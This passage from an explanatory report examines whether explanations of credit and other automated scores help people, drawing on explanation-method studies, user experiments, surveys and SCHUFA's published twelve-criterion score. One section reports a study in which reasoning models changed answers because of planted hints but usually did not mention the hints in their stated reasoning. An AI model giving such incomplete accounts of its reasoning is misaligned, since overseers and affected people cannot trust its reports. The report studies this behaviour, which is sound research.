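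The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations might work better on real networks. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including tables and images. They changed one fact at a time by up to 10% of its range, ran the network on the altered cases and recorded whether the output rose or fell. Then they tried to predict the direction of that change from the explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables, LIME and methods that measure the network's slope directly could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing.

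The result does not apply to linear models, for which most of these methods work, and it does not rule out explanations of complex models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. Counterfactual explanations work this way, so their argument against SHAP also supports using counterfactuals.

### How much of a model an explanation conveys

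The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its facts, the explanation should be enough to rebuild the model's predictions.

For SHAP, they calculated the shares for many cases in the training data. They sorted the cases by one fact, such as age, divided them into 20 groups, averaged that fact's shares within each group and joined the averages into a curve. They did the same for every other fact. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values up. They fitted only the overall level to improve the result. They tested this method on 13 real data sets and several artificial ones, with four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries.

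| Predictor | Average AUC for the real outcome |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Readable additive model fitted to the outcome | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The SHAP predictor correctly ranked about two fewer pairs per hundred than the black box, and nearly the same number as the readable model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results tend to contradict Rudin's view. A lender could keep the black box's extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would show.

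They also checked that the explanations contained the information. They used R² to measure how closely each rebuilt predictor matched the black box's outputs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.42, which is worse than guessing the average.

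The same trick exposed weaknesses in other tests of explanations. A good test should rate an intact explanation above a damaged copy. A measure called faithfulness correlation, which checks whether replacing some facts changes the output as the explanation implies, did so 98% of the time, and Selbæk and Hammer's own measure did so 97% of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few facts rated the damaged copy higher about two-thirds of the time, so an explanation that does well on them isn't necessarily faithful.

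Still, an explanation with a high AUC can be wrong about individuals. If half of all people in the all-or-nothing example have a steady job and half have an old account, independently of each other, the averaged SHAP curves produce a predictor that gives 0.75 to people with both, 0.25 to people with one and −0.25 to people with neither. This predictor ranks the people the model would approve above everyone else, so its AUC for the model's decisions is 1. Yet it implies that a person with both who loses the job would see their score fall by 0.5, when the true drop is 1.

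Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their rebuilt predictors, like additive models with only separate curves, cannot convey interactions between facts. They attribute the remaining gap between the black box and the additive predictors to these interactions. So the extra accuracy that would lead a lender to choose the black box comes from interactions that these explanations leave out.

The study also provides little evidence about borrowers. It used no loan data, as the researchers excluded a set of German credit records in which most columns had only two values. It averaged the shares of many people, whereas an applicant would see only her own. The study had no human participants, and the researchers note that an explanation spread over forty facts could score well and still be useless to a reader. They add that accuracy alone does not establish whether people can contest a decision.

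### What a regulator can do with an explanation

Explanations may be more useful to a regulator, which has many cases to look at and can choose what to ask. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that a regulator that bans complex models can lose more than it gains. Suppose it wants accurate credit scores but also wants lenders to approve minority applicants at a rate closer to that of other applicants. It could limit lenders to a model simple enough to inspect completely, or it could allow a complex model and restrict only a simple description of it. They prove that, under their assumptions, the second policy is better whenever the difference between what the lender and the regulator want is easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model.

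They tested the idea on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used boosted trees and 518 facts. The regulator's description of it was a linear regression that summarised its scores using five facts, and the regulator set the weights those facts had to have. A general description used the five facts that best predicted repayment. A targeted one used the five that best distinguished minority borrowers from others, since these were most likely to reveal the source of the gap.

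| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Linear model with five facts | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Boosted trees, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted description | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and what happened, so lower is better. With the targeted description, the complex model was more accurate than the five-fact model and more equal in its approvals. The results were similar with ten or twenty facts.

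The comparison makes simple models look worse than they need to. A linear model with all 518 facts had an AUC of 0.860, against 0.867 for the boosted trees, and a mean squared error of 0.0959. About 85% of the improvement over the five-fact model therefore came from using more facts, and the rest from combining them in a more complex way. Nobody could follow a sum with 518 terms, but the study did not test an additive model or a carefully optimised scorecard, either of which might have closed some of the gap with far fewer terms.

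The targeted description also answers only the regulator's question. It summarises how the scores treat groups on average, so a woman who has been refused a card could not use it to find out why.

Knowing which facts cause a disparity does not always help to remove it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) asked technology companies to suggest fairer versions of several credit models. Some companies used explanations to find the facts most responsible for the disparity and proposed dropping them. Dropping these facts did not make the models significantly fairer and made their predictions considerably worse. Automated searches for both accuracy and fairness did much better. The complex models in the study were also generally more accurate and fairer than the simpler ones. Explanations can therefore help a regulator set limits, but someone still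 has to test whether a proposed fix works.

### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can grade an essay or assess a loan application and then give its reasons in plain English. These reasons are easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but they are text the model generates, not measurements made by a separate method, so they may not match the calculation that produced the score. Reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it. If the model writes them first, they can influence the score, but so can anything else in the essay or the instructions.

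Researchers can test such reasons by changing one thing in the input. If the score changes but the stated reasons leave out the altered input, the reasons are incomplete. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such a test on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

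Both models date from early 2025, and they were tested on exam questions with planted hints rather than on essays or loan files. The models may also have used the reasons they gave, even when they left out the hint. But a pupil who reads that she lost marks for weak structure cannot tell from the comment whether her name or school also affected her grade. Her school could find out by having the model grade the essay several times with those details and several times without them.

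## Do people understand simple scores better, and do they want them?

People can predict the output of a short formula better when they can see it. But in experiments, seeing the formula did not help them notice its mistakes, and sometimes made them worse at it. Most people say they want explanations of automated decisions, but many would give up an explanation for a more accurate medical decision.

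### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of Manhattan flats with the help of a model. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Those given a model also saw the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model differed between them. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or just its output. The two-fact formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

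The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of them in a comparison group with no model. After ten practice flats, the others worked through twelve more. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The guessing task is a rough version of the test in which people recompute a score. Participants who saw the two-fact formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment. The longer formula also lowered the price for each additional room, which may have confused people. Still, eight terms is not many. The seven-line cards from FasterRisk are nearly as long, although whole-number points may be easier to add than dollar amounts.

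People may learn a short formula without trying. In a pilot study, participants estimated the prices of new flats before seeing the model's predictions. Those who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier flats made estimates closer to the predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants remembered what a bathroom was worth.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Participants with a model priced ordinary flats more accurately than participants without one, and would have done even better by copying its predictions. The researchers expected people who could read the two-fact formula to follow it more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model followed theirs, but both groups strayed about equally far from their model's predictions. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

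The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1.2 million and changes their estimate to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so they gave the model a weight of 0.5. People who saw the short formula again did not give the model significantly more weight than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing how it worked.

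To see whether people would notice a serious error, the researchers included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. Participants who saw a formula, short or long, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who saw only the output. The second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload: people busy with the formula's numbers may overlook the flat's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see the formula guessed correctly that the model would predict a high price, and that guess may have raised their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed the model would account for the odd layout, so they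 started from a lower number.

The other experiments give stronger support to the overload explanation. In the third, participants priced every flat before they saw any model, and those who later saw a formula priced the unusual flats no worse than other participants did. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers removed the guessing task, which also removed the anchor. Participants who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, they did about as well as the others. A lender could use similar remedies, such as asking applicants to check their files before showing them the scorecard.

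The researchers knew which flats the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. A published rule may therefore help the public mostly through the few people who study it closely, even if people who see it applied to one case at a time miss its faults.

### Teachers, property workers and four models

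Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested people who might use a model at work. They recruited 168 Americans who worked in schools and 168 in property rental and leasing. The school workers saw models that predict which pupils in Portugal will fail their final year. The property workers saw models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000.

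Each participant saw one readable model, either a linear formula or a tree diagram, and one random forest, either with or without a SHAP explanation. All participants also read an overview of how important each fact was in the model. They then predicted the model's output for one pupil or house and named the most important fact in the model overall.

Readable models and random forests did not differ significantly on either task. School workers predicted the output best with the random forest without SHAP, while property workers did best with the random forest and SHAP together. Participants who saw a tree did worst at naming the most important fact. Many chose the question at the top of the diagram, although the overview showed that another fact mattered more.

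Participants also rated how confusing each model was, and both groups found the readable models more confusing on average. The school workers' ratings varied widely within each kind of model.

| Model | School workers who saw it | Share who found it confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no explanation | 69 | 20% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 27% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 38% |
| Linear formula | 77 | 53% |

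The tree confused fewer people than the SHAP explanation, while the formula confused more than half. The unexplained forest may have scored best because it gave people the least to be confused about. Extra information seemed to help school workers who did not feel confused, since they were the best at predicting the output.

These results are weak evidence that people understand black boxes. The models gave yes-or-no answers, so a guess would be right half the time. A teacher may also expect a pupil with earlier failures to fail again without knowing anything about the model. Bell and colleagues admit that the second task misled some participants, who named the most important fact for the pupil or house in front of them instead of for the model as a whole. They did not ask anyone to predict the effect of a change or to find an error. Their results do show that people may not understand a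 model that is called readable, even when they work in the field.

### Finding errors in a credit decision

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an online experiment that comes closer to a refused borrower's situation. Participants judged whether credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm were wrong. The experiment covered the hardest of the four tests, finding a mistake and contesting it, and included both errors from incorrect data and errors from a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

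The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that 87.5% of judgements in a pre-test were correct, although the main experiment was more complex. The FCA found that the effect of an explanation depended on the type of error. Simply listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect entries harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by AFIA, an Australian finance industry association.

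The first half of this result resembles the experiment with the flats, where extra information seemed to distract people from the case itself. The second half is more encouraging for those who want lenders to publish their rules. Perhaps people notice a lender's wrong conclusion more easily when they can see what it considered.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that consumers also welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. But confidence is a poor guide to understanding, since a borrower could feel more confident and still miss that her file includes someone else's late payment.

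The participants in these three studies were not checking their own scores, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. A woman who has just lost a flat because of her score has more reason to study the details closely, and she knows which late payments are hers, so she may find errors that a paid participant would miss. But people who sign up for online studies may be more used to forms and numbers than many borrowers are. An experiment with real applicants would have to give some of them the full rule and others a short explanation, then count how many in each group found and corrected real errors.

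### Explanation or accuracy?

What people say they want depends on how a survey describes the choice. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024, using a randomly recruited panel. It told them that AI often aims to make faster and more accurate decisions than a human can, but that explaining how it reached a decision may not always be possible. Only 8% then said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision.

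Part of this support for explanations is support for human decision-makers. In the same survey, 37% said humans, not computers, should make such decisions and be able to explain them. This was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over, while those aged 18 to 34 most often said an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 65% chose a way to appeal against its decisions and 61% chose information about how it had reached them. Many were judging something unfamiliar, since only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether a person will repay a loan.

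*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found in seven studies with 2,475 people that they prioritized accuracy over interpretability. People valued explanations when these involved no trade-off. Representative samples in the United States and the UK rated the importance of explanations at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, and higher when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. People still wanted explanations from a model that was right 90% of the time, though slightly less than from one that was right 60% of the time.

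In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. They favoured it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them want explanations more. But these shifts were extremely small in the larger study, in which 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

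The slider made it seem that explanations require a large loss of accuracy. An AI that is not accurate at all is useless, however good its explanations are, but a readable model for loan data is usually only a little less accurate. Nussberger and colleagues also told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that this wording may have made accuracy more attractive. The British survey had the opposite weakness, because people could ask for explanations without learning how many extra mistakes might result.

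### What two citizens' juries chose

People may answer differently after they have had time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days questioning experts and discussing four uses of AI.

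For each use, the jurors voted for one of three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could follow all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as an expert, and people could tell which facts mattered but not how they mattered. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
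|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors put accuracy first because a wrong decision could kill someone or waste a kidney. They thought patients mainly needed to know that they had a match. One juror compared getting a match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order of the balls. This suggests that many people would not accept more mistakes in kidney allocation in exchange for rules they could read.

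In recruitment, jurors saw less need for accuracy because a job may have several suitable candidates, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. Yet most voted for the partial explanation, which shows applicants only which facts mattered and doesn't let them recompute their score. These jurors were content with much less than a scorecard. Full explanation got its largest share of votes in the case about offenders, but not a majority. Jurors there doubted that AI could judge such cases without human involvement and worried about biased data.

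Thirty-six people are too few for precise estimates. The two juries heard the same evidence about recruitment, but Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the partial explanation. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from anyone it would judge. Van der Veer and colleagues also assumed that explainability always reduces accuracy, but the loss is often small for tables of meaningful facts.

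### What job seekers value

The most recent of these studies is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). The researchers showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to have judge them. They varied six features of the systems at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

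| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
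| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

An explanation mattered less than half as much as the large cut in wrongful rejections, and somewhat less than a right to appeal. But the value of an explanation hardly changed with the error rate. If applicants wanted explanations and appeals only to catch mistakes, they should value them more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also see explanations and appeals as a sign of respect, which would fit the philosophical view that power over others needs a justification. The researchers cannot rule out other reasons, such as applicants doubting that an appeal would work in a system that makes many mistakes.

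The choices were hypothetical, and participants could not reject both systems. They also saw only the words "Meaningful explanation", without an example. Some may have pictured a table of points and others a clear letter about a neural network's decision, so an employer can't use their choices to decide which of the two to offer.

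## What happened when a credit bureau published a score people can add up?

SCHUFA, which had refused to tell OQ which facts had gone into her score, introduced a score on 17 March 2026 that people can work out for themselves. Nearly every adult in Germany has a SCHUFA file, so the change was a very large test of how people react to a score they can read. The new scorecard adds up points for twelve criteria to give a score from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks".

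### Adding up a score

According to SCHUFA, people can calculate the score from their own data without knowing any statistics. They can look up the data for free in an online account, which includes a tool that explains the formula. SCHUFA's website describes how criteria earn points, and *SCHUFA 2026 update*, Miller's guide for foreigners in Germany, lists the most points each criterion can earn. Lena, an invented borrower, has always paid her bills, rents her flat and has never taken out an instalment loan.

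| Criterion | Points | Lena's file | Lena's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none: 264; settled two years ago: 152; one year ago: 135; just settled: 100 | none | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | none: 117; one: 82; two: 44; three or more: 0 | none | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | none or one: 99; two: 71; three: 40; four or more: 0 | one | 99 |
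| Time at current address | under seven months: 0; then 6, rising to 63 in the tenth year; 15 years: 75; 20 years: 94 | ten and a half years | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | no card: 24; under six months: 0; one year: 23; five years: 59; ten years: 74; 15 years: 81 | six years | 59 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | no contract: 18; under three months: 0; one year: 12; four years: 23; ten years: 49; 20 years: 69 | ten years | 49 |
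| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | up to 66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | up to 61 | no loan | 61 |
| Mortgage | yes: 55; no: 0 | no | 0 |
| Identity check | reported: 38; not reported: 0 | reported | 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | under one year: 0; over two years: 36 | four years | 36 |
| Status of instalment loans | repaid: 19; no loan: 9; open or ended badly: 0 | no loan | 9 |
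| **Total** | **100 to 999** | | **861** |

The highest values add up to 999. The lowest possible score, 100, goes to someone who has just settled a default and gets no points for any other criterion. Lena's 861 puts her in the top band, "outstanding", which starts at 776 according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

Lena needs only addition to check her score, but predicting her next one is harder. If she orders shoes on account from a new online shop, the shop decides whether to ask SCHUFA about her. A second enquiry would lower her score by 28 points, unless it came within 28 days of the first, because SCHUFA would then count the two as one. After someone has lived at an address for a full year, SCHUFA also keeps them in the lower address category for another 30 days, so a person who recalculates their score on the anniversary of their move will get it wrong.

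The table also leaves out what happens when a debt collection company asks about a person who has not paid despite several reminders. The person's score falls for twelve months, but SCHUFA's description of the criterion does not give the number of points. People with an unpaid default get no score, and companies that ask about them learn only that the default exists.

### What the new score replaced

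The new score is meant to replace six industry scores from the 2016 generation, which cover banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that the new score also replaces the base score for consumers.

Reports disagree about how many criteria SCHUFA used before. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) puts the number at about 100, while BIIA, an association of business information companies, reports that SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria. The figures may count different things, since a bureau can have 250 criteria available and use only 100. SCHUFA's description of the industry scores lists five types of data, such as past defaults and the length of a person's credit history, but doesn't give the number of criteria.

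The same description does show that the formula no longer uses age. It lists date of birth among the data for the old scores, but none of the twelve new criteria is a person's age. SCHUFA also says that age, origin, sex and name do not count, according to Biallo, a German consumer finance publication.

Young people still lose points, because several criteria give more points as time passes. Suppose a 22-year-old opened his first bank account with an overdraft and got his first credit card at 18. He gets 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract and fewer than 59 of the 81 for his card, and careful behaviour cannot make these points rise faster.

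SCHUFA says it also cut the weight of enquiries from 40% of the old bank score to about 20% of the new one. Consumers can't check the old figure, but they can check the new one, because the two criteria for enquiries are worth at most 117 + 99 = 216 of the 999 points, or 22%.

People can add up their points, but they can't tell from the total whether the new score predicts defaults as well as the old ones did. SCHUFA's overview of the new score explains the points and the reasons for the change but gives no accuracy figures. Twelve criteria may well be enough, since readable models are usually almost as accurate as complex ones on loan data, but the gap varies. A loss of accuracy as large as the one in Alcarva's data would lead lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid, and those people would have no way of knowing it.

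SCHUFA could answer the question by calculating the AUC of the old and new scores for the same recent borrowers. But this comparison could understate the accuracy lost by using a simple model, because the old scores were designed for the borrowers of 2016. A fairer test would compare the twelve-criteria score with a complex model built from the same recent data.

### Drops that people could not explain

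In June 2026 the consumer federation vzbv published an analysis of complaints brought to its members' advice centres between March and May. The centres describe especially striking cases in detail, so the analysis shows what kinds of problem occur but, as vzbv acknowledges, not how common they are.

Many of the complaints concern sudden drops. One person fell from "outstanding" to "acceptable" and could not tell which factors were responsible or how to improve. Another complained that the new system had sharply lowered his score a day after the old one had moved him up. A man with more than 300,000 euros in readily available savings and no debts thought his score of 695 was unfair. His savings could not have raised it, because none of the twelve criteria measures income or wealth.

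People could not explain why their scores had dropped, even though the new score was meant to be clear, because they needed to know both the old and the new rules. The man with 695 points could use the new table to see where he had missed the other 304, but not to learn why an older, secret formula had rated him more highly. SCHUFA had warned that the old and new values were not directly comparable, so for some of these people the drop may have reflected only a change of scale. This kind of confusion should fade once people can compare one new score with the next.

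Other people knew the rule but still did not get an answer from SCHUFA. One wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another received a general explanation that ignored his specific questions.

A third person tried to contest an error, which is the hardest of the four tests of understanding. He disputed the age SCHUFA had recorded for his address, which is worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and it did not tell him where the date had come from. Still, the published criteria gave him something definite to dispute, when under the old scores he might never have known that the date mattered.

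### Rules that people understood and rejected

Some of the people who complained understood the criteria well enough to object to them. A man who regularly compares prices protested that SCHUFA takes points off him for changing providers. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Others objected to enquiries, because customers have no say in how often companies make them, and to the points for old credit cards, which one person thought served only the banks.

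Lena could lose many points through such ordinary decisions. If she moves to a new flat, she loses all 63 points for her address and falls to 798. If she then opens a cheaper current account while keeping the old one, she loses 35 more, which takes her to 763 and out of the top band. A new mobile phone contract that leads to a second enquiry from outside banking takes her to 735. She has then lost 126 points without missing a payment. Half of them return after a year if she makes no further changes, but she will not get the other half back until her tenth year in the new flat.

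SCHUFA defends these criteria with statistics. It says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to have payment difficulties, and it gives a similar reason for counting new accounts and cards. Both claims may be true, but the people who complained to vzbv were often asking whether it is fair to lower someone's score for a move that has not made her any less able to pay. Binns's objection to pricing insurance by sex applies here too, since moving may be correlated with defaults without causing them.

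Outsiders can use the table to find stranger results than the ones in the complaints. For example, two people might have files that differ only in their defaults and enquiries. The first settled a default two years ago and has had no enquiries since, so he gets 152 + 117 + 99 = 368 points for these three criteria. The second has never missed a payment, but over the past year she applied for three accounts or cards and four shops checked her credit, all more than 28 days apart. She gets 264 + 0 + 0 = 264 points, 104 fewer than he does.

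Getting a first credit card lowers a person's score, which is similarly surprising. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. The application also counts as an enquiry, which takes another 35 points from a person with no other recent enquiries, for a total loss of 59 points at first. After a year the enquiry no longer counts and the card earns 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

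These results don't prove that the points are wrong, because several applications in one year may be a worse sign than an old debt that someone has since paid. Publishing how many people in each group later defaulted would be the obvious way to check. Without those figures, a critic can show that a rule looks unfair and SCHUFA can reply that the statistics support it, but the public can't tell who is right. vzbv has asked lawmakers how they will ensure that the data and models behind credit scores are valid.

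The old scores reflected many of the same choices. SCHUFA says they used recent applications, the length of a person's credit history and data about addresses. Enquiries counted twice as much in the old bank score as they do now. Publication may therefore have made SCHUFA look harsher even where it had become more lenient. That is a disadvantage for a company that publishes its rule, but the public benefits because people can now argue about whether moving should lower a score by 63 points.

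### Living by the table

Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before they changed provider or signed a contract. SCHUFA encourages this. It advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, take out one large loan instead of several small ones, and make any new applications within a short period, since it counts those made within 28 days as one.

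The table lets people plan ahead, as Vredenburgh wants. Paying bills on time is good for almost everyone, but a customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect the age of her account misses out on savings. If she switches and closes the old account, she can lose the credit for having managed it well for ten years, because data protection law limits how long SCHUFA may keep counting a contract that has ended. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution, according to vzbv.

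### The scores that consumers do not see

Lena can calculate her 861 points before she applies for a loan, but she can't be sure the lender will look at them. SCHUFA reported in 2026 that about a quarter of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using it by the end of the year. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch, so SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028 to do so.

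Large customers have been slower to switch than small ones and probably make more checks each, so well under a quarter of decisions may rest on the new score. Until the remaining customers switch, a consumer can read one score while her bank uses another, although SCHUFA advertises that consumers and companies now see the same number.

SCHUFA will sell more than the twelve-criteria score even after 2028. According to Hesse, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in September 2026 that SCHUFA also offers lenders a separate mortgage score. SCHUFA introduced that score in the summer of 2025, and lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria. Both vzbv and AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, criticised SCHUFA because consumers cannot follow these additional assessments as they can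 the twelve-criteria score.

SCHUFA denied breaking a promise. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores. Its description of the new score supports this, since it names only those six. But a person who reads that her score is "completely transparent" could easily assume that the number she sees is the one a lender will use to decide on her mortgage.

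The mortgage score came before the public one, so SCHUFA cannot have created it in response to complaints about the twelve criteria. The 300 requests a week amount to about 15,600 a year, a small number for a bureau with files on 68 million people. The findings therefore show how lenders could move away from the public score without anyone noticing, but not that they are doing so. A bank that wants more detail than twelve criteria provide can buy some of the other data and put them into its own model, along with what it knows about a customer's income. The public score would remain just as easy to add up but have less influence on who gets a loan.

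The law gives consumers some protection against this, but vzbv asked in June whether the new section 37a would reliably cover every credit score that companies buy. Under the October court ruling, a person could get an explanation of her mortgage score only after a bank had relied on it to refuse her, whereas she can look up her points for the public score before she applies.

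## Does publishing a score make its makers answer for it?

Publishing a rule leads to a correction only if someone finds a fault in the rule or its results, someone whose complaint counts objects, and someone with power over the score changes it. After SCHUFA published its points, people found many rules to object to, but SCHUFA could defend those rules and keep them. Rystrøm and colleagues treat openness and accountability as separate values in government, and they define accountability as requiring a responsible actor who must answer for a decision.

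In the four cases below, access to data, a court, public anger or an official's decision did more to bring about a correction than a readable rule did.

### Houston: ratings that no teacher could check

From 2011, the Houston school district in Texas rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. A private company, SAS, calculated these ratings with a model called EVAAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. A teacher whose pupils gained 4 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.6, would score −4/1.6 = −2.5. Any score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups.

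The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective. Several teachers and their union sued in 2014, in one of more than a dozen such cases that unions brought around that time, according to Education Week (2017).

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little the teachers could check. SAS kept its formulas and software secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores it received. The district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert tried to do so and failed, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. A small mistake could change a teacher's rating, since a score of −2.01 earned a worse rating than −1.99.

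The district would not promptly correct a score even if someone found a mistake in it. It explained that changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could alter every other teacher's score. A teacher therefore could not have checked her own score with the published formula alone. She would also have needed the test results of all the pupils the model compared with hers.

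The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The samples had since been destroyed, so the men could not have them retested, and an appeal court found the dismissals unfair. The Houston court reasoned that teachers must likewise be able to test the scores that could cost them their jobs. In May 2017 it let their claim of an unfair procedure go forward. It said that if a public body's secret algorithm prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, and it did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets.

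The district settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The local union's president said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The teachers also challenged whether the scores measured good teaching, arguing that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain classes and that its results were unstable. The court rejected this part of their case because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that work only slightly. Similarly, Germany's Federal Court held that consumers have a right to learn how SCHUFA calculated a score, but not how informative the score is.

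### England: a simple rule that lasted four days

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without exams. Schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then used a statistical model to keep the national results close to those of earlier years.

In simplified form, the model started with the share of a school's recent pupils who had got each grade in a subject. It adjusted those shares for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, then gave out the grades in order of rank. If a school had 20 chemistry pupils and the adjusted share of A grades was 5%, only the top-ranked pupil would get an A, even if their teacher thought the second deserved one too.

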